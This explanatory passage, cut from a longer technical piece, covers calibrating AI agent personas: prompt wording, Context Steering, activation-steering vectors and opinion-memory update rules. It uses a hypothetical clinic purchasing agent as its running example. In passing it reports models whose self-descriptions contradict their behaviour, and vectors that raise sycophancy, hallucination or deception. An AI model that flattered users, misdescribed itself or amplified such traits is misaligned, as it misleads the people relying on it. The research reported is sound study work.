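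The specific questions predicted behavior much better when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. Excluding implicit bias, the correlation between what models said and what they did averaged 0.40, about what psychologists find in people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same tasks.

Much of the link disappeared when the task moved to a new conversation. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.22 to 0.12 for risk-taking. Averaged over all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the drop for sycophancy to priming. A model that has just answered questions about resisting pressure has those answers in its context, where they act like a mild instruction. Separate conversations are the realistic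 case for a long-running agent. Asking Marlow about its scepticism just before a purchase might make it more sceptical than usual for that purchase, which would give a misleading picture of its normal behaviour.

For implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes surprisingly made more stereotyped associations. Their self-descriptions consistently predicted the opposite of their behavior, with a correlation of −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones.

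Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model 30 character descriptions, which usually made its self-reports more consistent between conversations. But the descriptions didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The descriptions covered different people rather than one trait at several strengths, so this doesn't rule out that a precise and strongly worded trait would do better.

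The questionnaires might be at fault, since psychologists wrote the Big Five items for humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models had no personas, so the items tested their default character. Their answers were very consistent, but the average correlation with human ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait closest to caution, although human raters and LLM judges largely agreed about which models were guarded.

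Contreras also found a problem with using an LLM judge to check self-reports. Models' self-descriptions of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. This finding is tentative because it comes from 25 models and a single test that barely reached significance. Still, a developer who checked a persona with a questionnaire and an LLM judge could find that the two agreed while human readers rated the persona differently.

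Personas can still change behaviour. In the simulated surgery department, a description of the chair's temperament was enough to change most of the rulings. The most likely explanation for the difference is how directly the persona relates to the decision. An autocratic temperament has obvious consequences for how quickly a chair rules, whereas "agreeable" leaves open whether to change one's answer to a moral dilemma. If so, a developer who wants Marlow to be more sceptical would probably gain more from writing "ask who collected the data and how long the trial lasted" than from changing "very" to "extremely".

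### What a persona costs in accuracy

Developers often add an expert persona to get better answers, but the evidence that this works has long been mixed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) contrasts earlier reports of better reasoning with work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that personas in system prompts don't reliably improve factual answers. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that the effect depends on the task. According to their review, a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues found that assigned personas introduce implicit biases.

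Hu and colleagues tested 12 personas on six models, including small versions of Qwen and Mistral. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version of an expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. This happened even though the personas described competent experts and didn't ask for slanted answers.

An LLM judge scored answers to open-ended questions out of 10. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for programming. Hu and colleagues think the gains came from formatting and tone. The science persona added no knowledge, but it led the model to lay out answers in a way the judge preferred.

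One of their examples is the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Only one of the 36 outcomes, a double 1, is below 3, so the answer is 35/36. Mistral 7B got this right without a persona, but when given a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3 and got the answer wrong.

A persona did best when its wording described the behaviour under test. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. The long version of this persona helped about twice as much as the short one, even though extra length had damaged factual recall. Because stronger wording tends to be longer, a tester who compares a six-word neutral persona with a sixty-word sceptical one can't tell whether a fall in accuracy came from the scepticism or the length.

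Some persona prompts call for poor work more directly. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) applied the adjective method to five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The prompt for low conscientiousness described the model as extremely careless, extremely lazy and extremely negligent, among other things. It significantly lowered scores on MMLU and on tests of truthfulness and ethics. The models may have answered carelessly simply because they were following the prompt.

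GPT-4.1 changed on both general knowledge and safety tests, while some of the other models kept roughly the same MMLU score but changed on the safety tests. A developer who checks a persona against one general benchmark could miss the damage to safety. Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to personas because they are better at acting them out. Hu and colleagues found something similar among ordinary instruction-tuned models: those optimised most for following system prompts gained the most in safety and lost the most in accuracy.

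Reasoning models may respond differently. In two models trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, almost any persona improved scores on reasoning, programming and science, whether or not its expertise matched the question. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text, which seems to have triggered longer reasoning. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the losses may be larger or smaller in current ones.

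To recover the lost accuracy, Hu and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model instead of adding another instruction. The add-on has a switch that turns on the persona's influence only for requests where it helps, which were identified by having the model compare its own answers with and without the persona. The system, PRISM, kept the gains in style and safety and maintained accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A developer who can't train a model could get some of the same benefit by having the harness leave the persona out of calls that only look up a fact or do a calculation.

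### Choosing a strength for a task

A strong slant does little harm when the persona mainly affects tone or when somebody else makes the decision. A character in a game can be as suspicious as the plot requires. A reviewer whose only job is to find faults in a plan can also be one-sided, as long as the review's reader knows this and has other advice. The rehabilitation physician in the simulated surgery department had this kind of role. A safety monitor can use strong wording too, though its developer should count how many harmless requests it refuses.

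A persona should be weak or absent for factual questions, calculations and programming. The same applies when one agent decides alone about somebody's health, money or legal position, because no other agent can correct its bias. Many jobs combine such tasks with others that benefit from a persona. For example, Marlow could extract the figures from a supplier's report and calculate a pump's yearly cost without using its profile, so that the sceptical wording doesn't affect the arithmetic. It could then use the profile to judge whether the figures are trustworthy.

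How sceptical Marlow should be in that last step depends on how harmful its mistakes are. Suppose it reviews 100 claims, half of them sound. With mild wording, it rejects 35 of the 50 unsound claims and 5 of the 50 sound ones, which makes 80 correct judgements. With strong wording, it rejects 48 unsound claims and 30 sound ones, which makes 68. The strong wording is less accurate overall, but it catches 13 more unsound claims while wrongly rejecting 25 more sound ones. It is the better choice if accepting an unsound claim does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a sound one (25/13 ≈ 1.9). That may well be true when the claims are about a pump that keeps patients alive, but probably isn't when they are about office chairs.

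These numbers are invented, but a clinic could get real ones by running old purchases through Marlow at several strengths. The test would need to include enough sound claims. If every claim were flimsy, an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score, so the strongest wording would always appear best.

### Why a neutral setting can still have a slant

Fitz and colleagues warn against assuming that setting every trait to its midpoint restores the plain model. Their medium prompt told models to be neither high nor low on a trait, which changes the character a model already has from its training. *The Personality Illusion* found that instruction-tuned models score higher on openness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism, in self-reports than models without that training. A medium setting may therefore make an instruction-tuned model less agreeable.

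Leaving the persona out doesn't produce a neutral agent either. According to *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024), models typically lean to the economic left and towards social liberalism on a widely used political test. Some defaults are welcome, such as the tendency towards the truth that Chuang and colleagues saw in their simulations. Others may be harder to notice. The surgery chair without a persona still had its own rate of operating at once, and that rate isn't necessarily right.

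To find out what the midpoint does, a developer needs to run the same cases with no profile, a neutral profile and the intended profile. For Marlow, comparing the sceptical profile only with the neutral one (3, 3, 3) could be misleading. If the model's answers are already sceptical of suppliers' trials without a profile, a scepticism score of 3 might make them less sceptical, and part of the apparent effect of a 5 would come from undoing that change.

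## Setting strength inside the model and calibrating it

Wording is an indirect way to set a persona's strength, because nobody knows in advance how much "extremely" will add to "sceptical". Context Steering and activation steering use a number instead. Context Steering adjusts the scores from which the model picks each word, and activation steering changes the model's internal states while it writes. Both allow finer steps than adverbs do, but a developer still has to measure how each value affects the answers.

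### Scaling the profile's effect on each word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run the model twice at each step, once with a piece of background text and once without it. The difference between the two scores is the influence of that text on the token. Their method multiplies the influence by a number, λ, and adds the result to the score. If the background text is a persona profile, the formula is:

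adjusted score = score with profile + λ × (score with profile − score without profile)

Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary score with the profile in the prompt. At λ = −1, the two copies of that score cancel, leaving only the score without the profile, so the profile has no effect. Values between −1 and 0 weaken the profile's effect, and values above 0 exaggerate it.

Suppose Marlow has written "The clinic should" and only two tokens can follow, "buy" and "wait". Without the profile, the model scores them 2 and 1. With the profile, it scores them 1.5 and 2, so the profile lowers "buy" by 0.5 and raises "wait" by 1. The probability of "wait" is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the score of "wait" minus the score of "buy".

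| λ | Score for "buy" | Score for "wait" | Probability of "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 97% |

Each step in λ widens the gap by 1.5, but the probability rises by 35 percentage points, then 26, then 9, so even in this small example, equal steps in the setting change behaviour by unequal amounts.

Setting λ to −1 removes the profile more completely than Hindsight's β = 0, which leaves the trait sentence in the prompt. Opinions already stored in the memory bank still have an effect because they appear in both runs and don't cancel.

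He and colleagues tested the method mainly on small Llama 2 models, using facts about the user rather than a persona for the agent. Fifteen people rated 70 film descriptions written for somebody who liked a particular genre. They found the descriptions more personalised as λ rose from −1 to 3, with a correlation of 0.67. For a comedy fan asking about *Blade Runner 2049*, the ordinary prompt produced a warning that the film isn't much of a comedy. At the highest setting, the model found comic relief in Jared Leto's delivery. The method changed the content as well as the tone, but it exaggerated the film's humour to suit the user. A sceptical profile at a high λ might similarly lead Marlow to find faults that aren't there.

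Accuracy on a set of science questions fell only slightly, by no more than 4.6% at λ = 3, but values of 4 or more usually caused numerical problems. Running the model twice roughly doubled the computation. Values below −1 didn't reliably produce the opposite of the background text. For example, when the text said the user was weak in science, a λ of −3 led to a plain textbook explanation rather than one suited to an expert. A developer who wants a trusting agent should therefore write a trusting profile instead of subtracting a sceptical one.

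He and colleagues also give a version for several pieces of background text, each with its own λ, so Marlow's scepticism and literalism could have separate settings. This version starts from the score without any background text, so λ = 0 removes a text's effect and λ = 1 gives it roughly its normal effect. A developer who switches between the versions has to shift every setting by 1.

The calculation can also run backwards, estimating which value of λ would have made a finished text most likely. He and colleagues used this to rank hateful tweets by how strongly they expressed an implied claim, and the results matched three people's ratings better than the scores a model gave when asked directly. The same calculation might show how strongly Marlow's old answers reflect its profile, but the paper doesn't test it on an agent's persona.

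### Adding a trait to the model's internal states

Activation steering intervenes earlier, by changing a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers, so shifting the activations in one direction can, for example, make the answers more flattering. A persona vector is such a direction, which software extracts using a written description of the trait. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes the method and applies it to 53 traits.

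To extract a vector for scepticism, a developer would first have the model answer a set of questions under two opposed instructions, one to be sceptical and one to be trusting. At a chosen layer, the software averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activation in sceptical answers − average activation in trusting answers

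Much of what the two sets share, such as their subject matter, cancels out. When the agent later answers a question, the prompt no longer has to mention scepticism, because the software adds α × v to the activations at that layer for every token. The coefficient α sets how far the activations move.

Extracting a vector doesn't take much data. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used five positive and five negative instructions with 20 questions, for 200 answers per trait. More examples helped, at least for a vegan persona, because the vector could be applied at higher coefficients before the quality of the answers collapsed. The distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict how well steering would work (the correlation was −0.045 across 50 behaviours), so a developer can't tell from the examples alone whether a vector will be effective.

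### Why a coefficient is not a degree of persona

A coefficient of 2 means different things in different papers, partly because researchers scale their vectors differently. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, set the length of every trait direction to 1 and used coefficients from 4 to 12. Zeng and colleagues kept each vector's original length and used coefficients no higher than 2.5.

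Even with the same method, the same coefficient also has different effects on different traits and models. Zeng and colleagues had an LLM judge score answers from 0 to 100 for each trait, then compared the scores at α = 0 and α = 2.5. For general traits such as sarcasm and optimism, steering added an average of 21.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. For nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, it added only 3.8 and 2.4.

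The task-related traits moved so little mainly because both models already showed them strongly. The same was true of empathy, so turning up an empathy vector could have almost no effect on an agent that was already warm. Exaggeration and rudeness were much easier to increase. Zeng and colleagues connect this pattern with research on the Assistant Axis, a direction associated with a model's default character. They conclude that a slider is a poor metaphor for a persona vector. Their exact figures are less certain than the pattern, since gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers as well as Qwen's, and they didn't test random vectors for comparison.

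A profile with several traits is even harder to calibrate. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two trait vectors at once, each at a coefficient of 2.5, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one stayed strong while the other scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone, and in 40, both lost more than 20 points. Lower coefficients might combine better, but Marlow has three traits, and their settings could easily interfere with one another if a developer chose them one at a time.

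Adjusting the coefficient for each case doesn't remove the differences in how strongly steering works. Bhandari and colleagues looked for the highest coefficient that kept judged fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5. The gap in neuroticism between steering up and steering down was then 3 points on a five-point scale in Llama 3 8B, but only 1 point in Ministral 8B. Checking fluency alone would also have missed a loss in reasoning accuracy. When they steered Ministral towards neuroticism, its fluency score was still 4.1, but its accuracy on a test of science reasoning fell from 83% to 74%.

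### When more steering gives less persona

Raising the steering coefficient doesn't always strengthen the trait. Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B, with targets that included personality traits, deception, and personas such as pirates and famous scientists. Trait expression usually followed an inverted U, peaking at a low or moderate coefficient. Coherence and relevance to the question fell as the coefficient rose, and approached zero at the highest settings. Two coefficients can therefore produce the same trait score even though the answers at the higher one are badly damaged.

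Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of this with a mathematical analysis, which they checked on eleven language models. As α grows, the added vector outweighs everything else in the activations, until the model's next-token scores depend on the vector and not on the question. At an extreme setting for "evil", the most likely tokens included "horrifying", "destruction" and "terror", which relate to evil but don't form an answer from an evil character.

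Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict that the presence of a trait will rise in an S-shaped curve and level off as the setting increases, and most of their experiments matched this. Their curve differs from Bas and Novak's inverted U, but the two papers scored different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked a judge whether the concept was present at all, whereas Bas and Novak asked how strongly an answer exhibited the trait, which is harder to show in broken text. Some of the experiments also stopped following the S shape at high settings, when the model began producing punctuation instead of words.

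Small coefficients do comparatively little damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Near zero, the damage grows with the square of the coefficient α, so halving α cuts it to about a quarter. The coefficient at which a given word becomes most likely also varies with the prompt, so no fixed value is best for every question.

Steering also suits some parts of a persona better than others. In Bas and Novak's comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above prompting at 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A vector can shift a general tendency but can't supply the facts of somebody's life. This suggests steering only Marlow's scepticism, if anything, and leaving its name, job and instructions in the prompt.

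### Turning a requested score into a setting

A developer can choose a coefficient by deciding how much coherence to give up. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search between 0 and 10, raising the coefficient if the answers are more coherent than required and lowering it if they are less so. This finds a setting with a known level of coherence, which is useful for comparing methods fairly, but it doesn't let a developer ask for a particular amount of scepticism.

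Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, start from the amount of the trait. A developer requests an average score from 0 to 100, and calibration finds the setting that should produce it. Their system, PersonaDose, uses a small trained network instead of a fixed vector. The network reads a description of the trait and changes the activations in three steps, and a number called the flow time sets how strongly it does so. The calibration itself needs only a setting that can go up or down:

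1. Take 20 questions that tend to bring out the trait. Use ten for calibration and keep the other ten for the final test.
2. Generate ten answers to each calibration question at 13 strengths, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. An LLM judge scores every answer for the trait and separately for coherence.
3. Average the trait scores at each strength and fit a curve that can rise or stay flat but never fall.
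4. Find the lowest strength at which the curve reaches the requested score. If the curve never covers that score, mark the request as unreachable.
5. Fix the strength, generate ten answers to each of the ten new questions, and compare their average with the request. Check their coherence too.

Step 3 uses isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring results that are in the wrong order. Suppose the average scores at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 10, 30, 26 and 60. The drop from 30 to 26 is probably noise, so the fit replaces both with their average, 28. A requested score of 40 is 12/32 of the way from 28 to 60, which gives a strength of 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.25, or about 0.84. A requested score of 28 falls on the flat part of the curve, between 0.5 and 0.75, and the rule is to use the lower strength, 0.5.

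This fit can go wrong if the strengths extend past the point where scores peak and begin to fall. If the average scores are 20, 60, 80, 50 and 30, the fit replaces the last four with their average, giving 20, 55, 55, 55 and 55, because its curve cannot fall. A request for 80 would then look unreachable, even though the third setting produced it. A developer should therefore check the raw averages first and leave out any settings beyond the peak.

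Jin and colleagues treated an average coherence of 75 out of 100 as the minimum for usable answers. Coherence here means that the text is intelligible, so a fluent but false answer can pass. A setting that meets the minimum during calibration also has to be checked on new questions. For three traits, they chose the strongest setting that met the minimum during calibration. On new questions, the answers still met it for all three traits in Gemma, but for only two in Qwen and one in Llama.

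### How close the answers came

The main test covered seven traits, including sycophancy, humour and apathy, with requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 on each, or 28 requests per model.

| Model | Reachable requests, out of 28 | Average miss, in points | Reachable and at least 75 for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14 | 4.7 | 13 |

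Gemma had the smallest average miss, but that average excludes the half of the requests that were out of its range. Some requests were too high for the system to reach, while others were below the model's normal level. Only one optimism request was reachable in each model, mainly because the models were already optimistic and the settings could only increase the trait. A developer whose agent is too cautious by default would have the same problem, and would need a setting that can also reduce a trait.

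Sycophancy in Qwen3-8B was one of the best cases.

| Requested score | Flow time | Average score on new questions | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 12.9 | 7.08 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 37.1 | 2.87 |
| 60 | 1.49 | 56.3 | 3.75 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 80.5 | 0.50 |

The four misses (7.08, 2.87, 3.75 and 0.50) average 3.55 points. Raising the request from 40 to 60 took about half as much extra flow time as either of the other two steps. Without calibration, evenly spaced settings would have produced unevenly spaced degrees of sycophancy.

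Control was less accurate for other traits. In Llama, requests for 20 and 40 on hallucination, the tendency to state invented facts, gave scores of 38.3 and 46.1, a gap of about 8 points instead of 20. In Qwen, a request for 80 on hallucination gave 61.3. An average error of about 6 points is small enough to separate a mild persona from a strong one in most cases, but too large to treat 55 and 60 as different settings.

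The requested score applies to the average over many answers, and a single answer can score far from it. In one published example from a later version of the Llama system, an answer scored 83 when the requested sycophancy was 40. For an agent that makes one important purchase a month, the spread of scores matters as much as the average.

A calibration also applies only to one model and one version of the steering system. The flow time for a sycophancy score of 40 was 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma. After further training of the Qwen network, the flow time for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Jin and colleagues didn't measure how badly the old setting performed after the update, but they recommend recalibrating after any such change.

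The procedure also works with ordinary steering vectors. Across 12 requests on three traits in Qwen, calibrated vectors could reach nine and missed by 8.2 points on average. The updated PersonaDose could reach 11 and missed by 6.2. PersonaDose covered a wider range while keeping the answers coherent, but the two averages don't show that it is more accurate because they cover different requests.

### Calibrating a prompt in the same way

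Jin and colleagues didn't calibrate prompts, but their procedure would probably work for prompts too, because it needs only a set of ordered settings and a way to score the answers. The settings could be Hindsight's five levels of scepticism, several wordings of β, or values of λ.

Marlow's score should be based on its decisions rather than on how sceptical its answers sound to a judge. Suppose the clinic has old supplier claims that later proved unsound. It runs half of them through Marlow at each of five levels of scepticism, and Marlow rejects 20%, 34%, 30%, 62% and 70%. The fitted values are 20%, 32%, 32%, 62% and 70%. If the clinic wants Marlow to reject at least 60% of such claims, it should choose level 4 and then check that level on the other half. It should also run sound claims at the same level to see how many Marlow wrongly rejects.

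Wording is harder to adjust in small steps than a coefficient. A developer can't set scepticism to 3.5 in a prompt and expect a result halfway between 32% and 62%, because the model may not treat 3.5 as a midpoint. If neither level 3 nor level 4 is suitable, the developer has to write and measure a new wording. The other traits should be at their intended levels during each measurement, because Serapio-García and colleagues found that control over one trait can weaken when a prompt sets several.

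### Access, model size and long sessions

Many developers can't use the internal methods. Activation steering requires access to the model's activations, which usually means running an open model. Context Steering needs less access, but the provider must return token scores. Scores for only the few most likely tokens may not be enough, because a token that is likely with the profile can be missing from the list returned without the profile.

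The evidence also comes from small models. Jin and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model Bhandari and colleagues tested had 24 billion. Larger models may respond differently to steering, and the numbers from these tests won't apply to them.

The calibration in *Persona Dosing* used single short answers, while a long-running agent builds up a history. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows that a good result on the first turn doesn't guarantee one on the twentieth. It chose steering settings on the first turn of a conversation with Qwen3-8B, then kept them for 20 turns. With plain vector addition, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck in repetitive loops. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%. The paper's own steering method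 was ahead of the prompt by the end, so the decline isn't inevitable.

Repeating the intervention seems to help. In *DIAL* (2026), a system that steered every token still had a concept score of 0.69 at turn 10, down from 1.13 at turn 2. By then, the effect of an instruction given only in the first message had faded to about the level of no steering. This comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage, since an agent's harness can include the persona in every call.

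A developer can save a vector and its coefficient in a file and reapply them in a new session, but this preserves only a general tendency. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) points out that a stored shift is a fixed average, so it can keep only what is the same for every later question. Marlow's wariness of suppliers might survive, but the fact that a particular supplier ran its own six-week trial would not, nor would Marlow's opinion of that supplier. Both of these details must be stored in the memory bank.

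## Storing opinions and updating them with evidence

For an agent to keep a viewpoint and still learn, its software has to store the viewpoint separately from the conclusions it leads to. Marlow's scepticism should stay at 5 all year, but its opinion of a supplier should improve if that supplier's pumps last. The original Hindsight design gives each opinion its own confidence score, which can rise and fall with the evidence while the profile stays the same.

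Latimer and colleagues divide the memory bank into four stores. Three hold facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, and neutral summaries of people and things. The fourth holds opinions, so that a developer can distinguish the agent's conclusions from what it has learned.

Each opinion record contains a statement with a brief reason, a confidence score from 0 to 1, the time the agent formed the opinion, the people and things it mentions, and the bank it belongs to. For example, one of Marlow's might read "I think this supplier overstates reliability because it relies on its own short trials", with a confidence of 0.70 and a date in March. A score near 1 means firm conviction, and a low score means the agent should give up the view easily. The model chooses the initial score itself, so 0.70 doesn't mean 70% of such opinions prove right.

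### The update rule

When new facts enter the bank, Hindsight searches for opinions that mention the same people or things or have a similar meaning. A language model then assesses how each fact relates to each opinion, and the opinion's confidence, c, changes by a fixed step, α.

| The model's judgement of the new fact | New confidence |
|---|---|
| It reinforces the opinion | c + α, but no higher than 1 |
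| It weakens the opinion | c − α, but no lower than 0 |
| It contradicts the opinion | c − 2α, but no lower than 0 |
| It is neutral | c |

After a contradiction, Hindsight may also rewrite the statement. In the paper's example, an agent starts with a confidence of 0.70 that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science. A fact about Python's dominance in AI software raises this to 0.85. Later facts about the speed and growing use of alternatives such as Julia and Rust lower it to 0.55, and the statement becomes "Python is strong for data science but has trade-offs".

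Latimer and colleagues don't give a value for α, but 0.15 fits. One supporting fact gives 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, and one contradiction then gives 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. Two weakening facts would also lower 0.85 to 0.55, so readers can't tell from the score whether the agent met one contradiction or two weakening facts.

The example also gives too low a score to the new statement, that Python has trade-offs. The facts about Julia and Rust count against the old statement but support the new one, so confidence in the new one should be high, yet it keeps the reduced score. Vectorize's early documentation has a similar example about the database Redis, whose scores go from 0.85 to 0.90, 0.65 and 0.80. No single α fits these numbers. If one supporting fact adds 0.05, one contradiction should subtract 0.10, not 0.25. The agent's statement changes at both of the last two steps, so whoever wrote the example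 may have assumed that the model picks a new score for each new statement. Picking a new score would make more sense than applying the published rule.

### Order and repetition

Because scores can't go above 1 or below 0, the order of the evidence can change the result. Suppose Marlow has a confidence score of 0.70 that a pump is reliable, then receives three supporting facts and one contradiction, with α = 0.15. If the supporting facts come first, the score goes to 0.85, 1.00, 1.00 and then 0.70. If the contradiction comes first, it goes to 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and then 0.85. The third supporting fact has no effect in the first case because the score is already 1.00.

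The step also stays the same however much evidence the agent already has, so one new fact moves an opinion based on 200 facts as far as one based on two. A large independent trial moves the opinion no more than an anecdote does if the model judges both to be supportive.

Repetition is a more practical problem. Two supporting facts raise Marlow's confidence from 0.70 to complete certainty, even if the second only repeats the first. A supplier could cause this by citing its six-week trial in a brochure and again in an email. The rule doesn't check whether two facts share a source, so Marlow's only protection is that the model might classify the second as neutral.

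Counting every source only once would cause the opposite error. If each report is right 65% of the time and both answers are equally likely at the start, one report makes its answer 65% likely. Three agreeing reports with independent errors make it about 86% likely, because their odds multiply to (0.65/0.35)³ ≈ 6.4 to 1. Three copies of one report leave it at 65%.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models reports of this reliability, three from each of two sources, and told them to count each source once. This instruction brought Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates closer to the correct probability when the reports from a source were copies, but made them worse when the reports' errors were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, and their estimates also got worse for independent reports because they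 discarded useful evidence. Marlow should therefore record where each fact came from, so that it can count three emails about one trial as one piece of evidence but count three hospitals' repair logs separately.

Other update rules avoid some of these problems. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have each supporting observation remove a share, Δ, of the remaining doubt:

new confidence = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − Δ), but no higher than 0.99

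With Δ = 0.5, two supporting facts raise 0.70 to 0.85 and then to about 0.93, rather than to 1. Stronger evidence can have a larger Δ, but the formula would count a repeated fact twice. The memory also keeps rival explanations, so an agent that can't reach an online service sees both "it has failed" and "it is temporarily overloaded". The system had the best average results among the memory systems compared on LoCoMo and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, though neither benchmark tests a persona.

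### How a slant can reinforce itself

In Hindsight, the profile affects how the agent forms an opinion. The rule for updating that opinion uses neither β nor the trait scores. Latimer and colleagues suggest that a cautious profile could use a smaller α, but leave this to future work.

Marlow answers a question with its profile in the prompt. The model then extracts opinions from the answer and scores its confidence in them, using a second prompt that doesn't include the facts Marlow retrieved. The score therefore depends on how the answer is worded, so a high β, which encourages more opinionated language, could raise it without any more evidence.

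Hindsight stores the opinion and can retrieve it the next time someone asks about that supplier. Marlow then sees its earlier verdict beside the facts, which may make its next answer harsher. Hindsight may extract a firmer opinion from that answer, so the slant could grow even if the supplier did nothing new.

The agent's own statements could also be counted as evidence for its opinions. In their July 2026 paper, Latimer and colleagues describe an add-on that automatically stores each conversation after the agent responds. If Marlow says in two conversations that the supplier exaggerates, the model might treat both remarks as support for Marlow's existing opinion and raise it from 0.70 to 1.00. Neither paper reports this happening or describes a step to prevent it.

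A bad opinion may still affect answers even when its confidence score is low. The 2025 design doesn't use confidence to rank memories, so an opinion at 0.05 can rank as high as one at 0.95. The score can affect the answer only if it is included in the model's prompt, and the paper doesn't specify whether it is. A developer building a similar store should include the score in the prompt or leave out opinions that fall below a chosen score.

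### Experiments on stored memories

Experiments on other systems suggest that stored memories can both entrench an agent's views and change them. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had 18 agents without personas discuss in pairs how much funding an item should receive. When 16 of them started out in favour of full funding for a neutrally described item, 7% of Llama 3 agents held that view at the end if they could not see their past opinions, compared with 28% if they could. Llama 3 agents tended to compromise, and seeing their earlier opinions made them less likely to do so.

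The effect varied between runs and between models. With Mistral, full funding rose only from 1% to 4%, while the share of agents that gave the item nothing or refused to name an amount fell from 96% to 75%. Memory therefore changed the outcome for Mistral but did little to preserve the majority's original view.

*Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents take their memories to a new setting. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini took part in a simulated social network or economy, then completed a test of cognitive biases. The researchers compared their scores with those of agents that had no earlier memories.

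Memories of the social network increased the agents' preference for immediate rewards and their favouritism towards their own group. Memories of the economy strengthened the endowment effect (valuing something more because one owns it). They also reduced loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than gains) and survivorship bias (judging by successes and overlooking failures). Kuroki and colleagues suggest that the agents had grown used to real gains and losses, but they didn't test this explanation.

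The result is good evidence that memories can shift an agent's reasoning without a change to its model, and that the direction depends on the agent's experiences. A year of disputes with suppliers might make Marlow more suspicious than its profile calls for, and a year of smooth deliveries less suspicious. But the agents moved only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a shift would keep growing.

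*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) comes closer to testing a loop, although it concerns facts about users rather than an agent's opinions. Support agents brought up details they remembered about simulated users, who confirmed them or let them pass. This self-reinforcing loop entrenched incorrect details as well as correct ones. Intervening at the agent's response, where the loop started, weakened it most. If the same holds for opinions, Marlow should avoid presenting an old verdict as settled, because a busy manager who doesn't object may seem to agree.

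A slant can also spread between agents that share a memory bank. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), an agent learned to write long answers because its evaluator preferred them, and its experiences were stored in a shared memory. A later agent that retrieved them also wrote long answers, although its own evaluator had no such preference. The effect was detectable when only 20% of the memories were biased, but it didn't occur in every system. If a clinic replaced Marlow with a more trusting agent that used Marlow's stored memories, the new agent might pick up some of Marlow's suspicion.

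### When a user rewrites the background

Hindsight's 2025 design also updates the agent's background, the short first-person text that goes into the system prompt with the traits. When a user supplies new details, a language model merges them into the text, usually favours the new information when the two conflict, and keeps the result to a few hundred characters. In Latimer and colleagues' example, the background "I was born in Colorado" changes to match when a user tells the agent that it was born in Texas and has ten years of startup experience.

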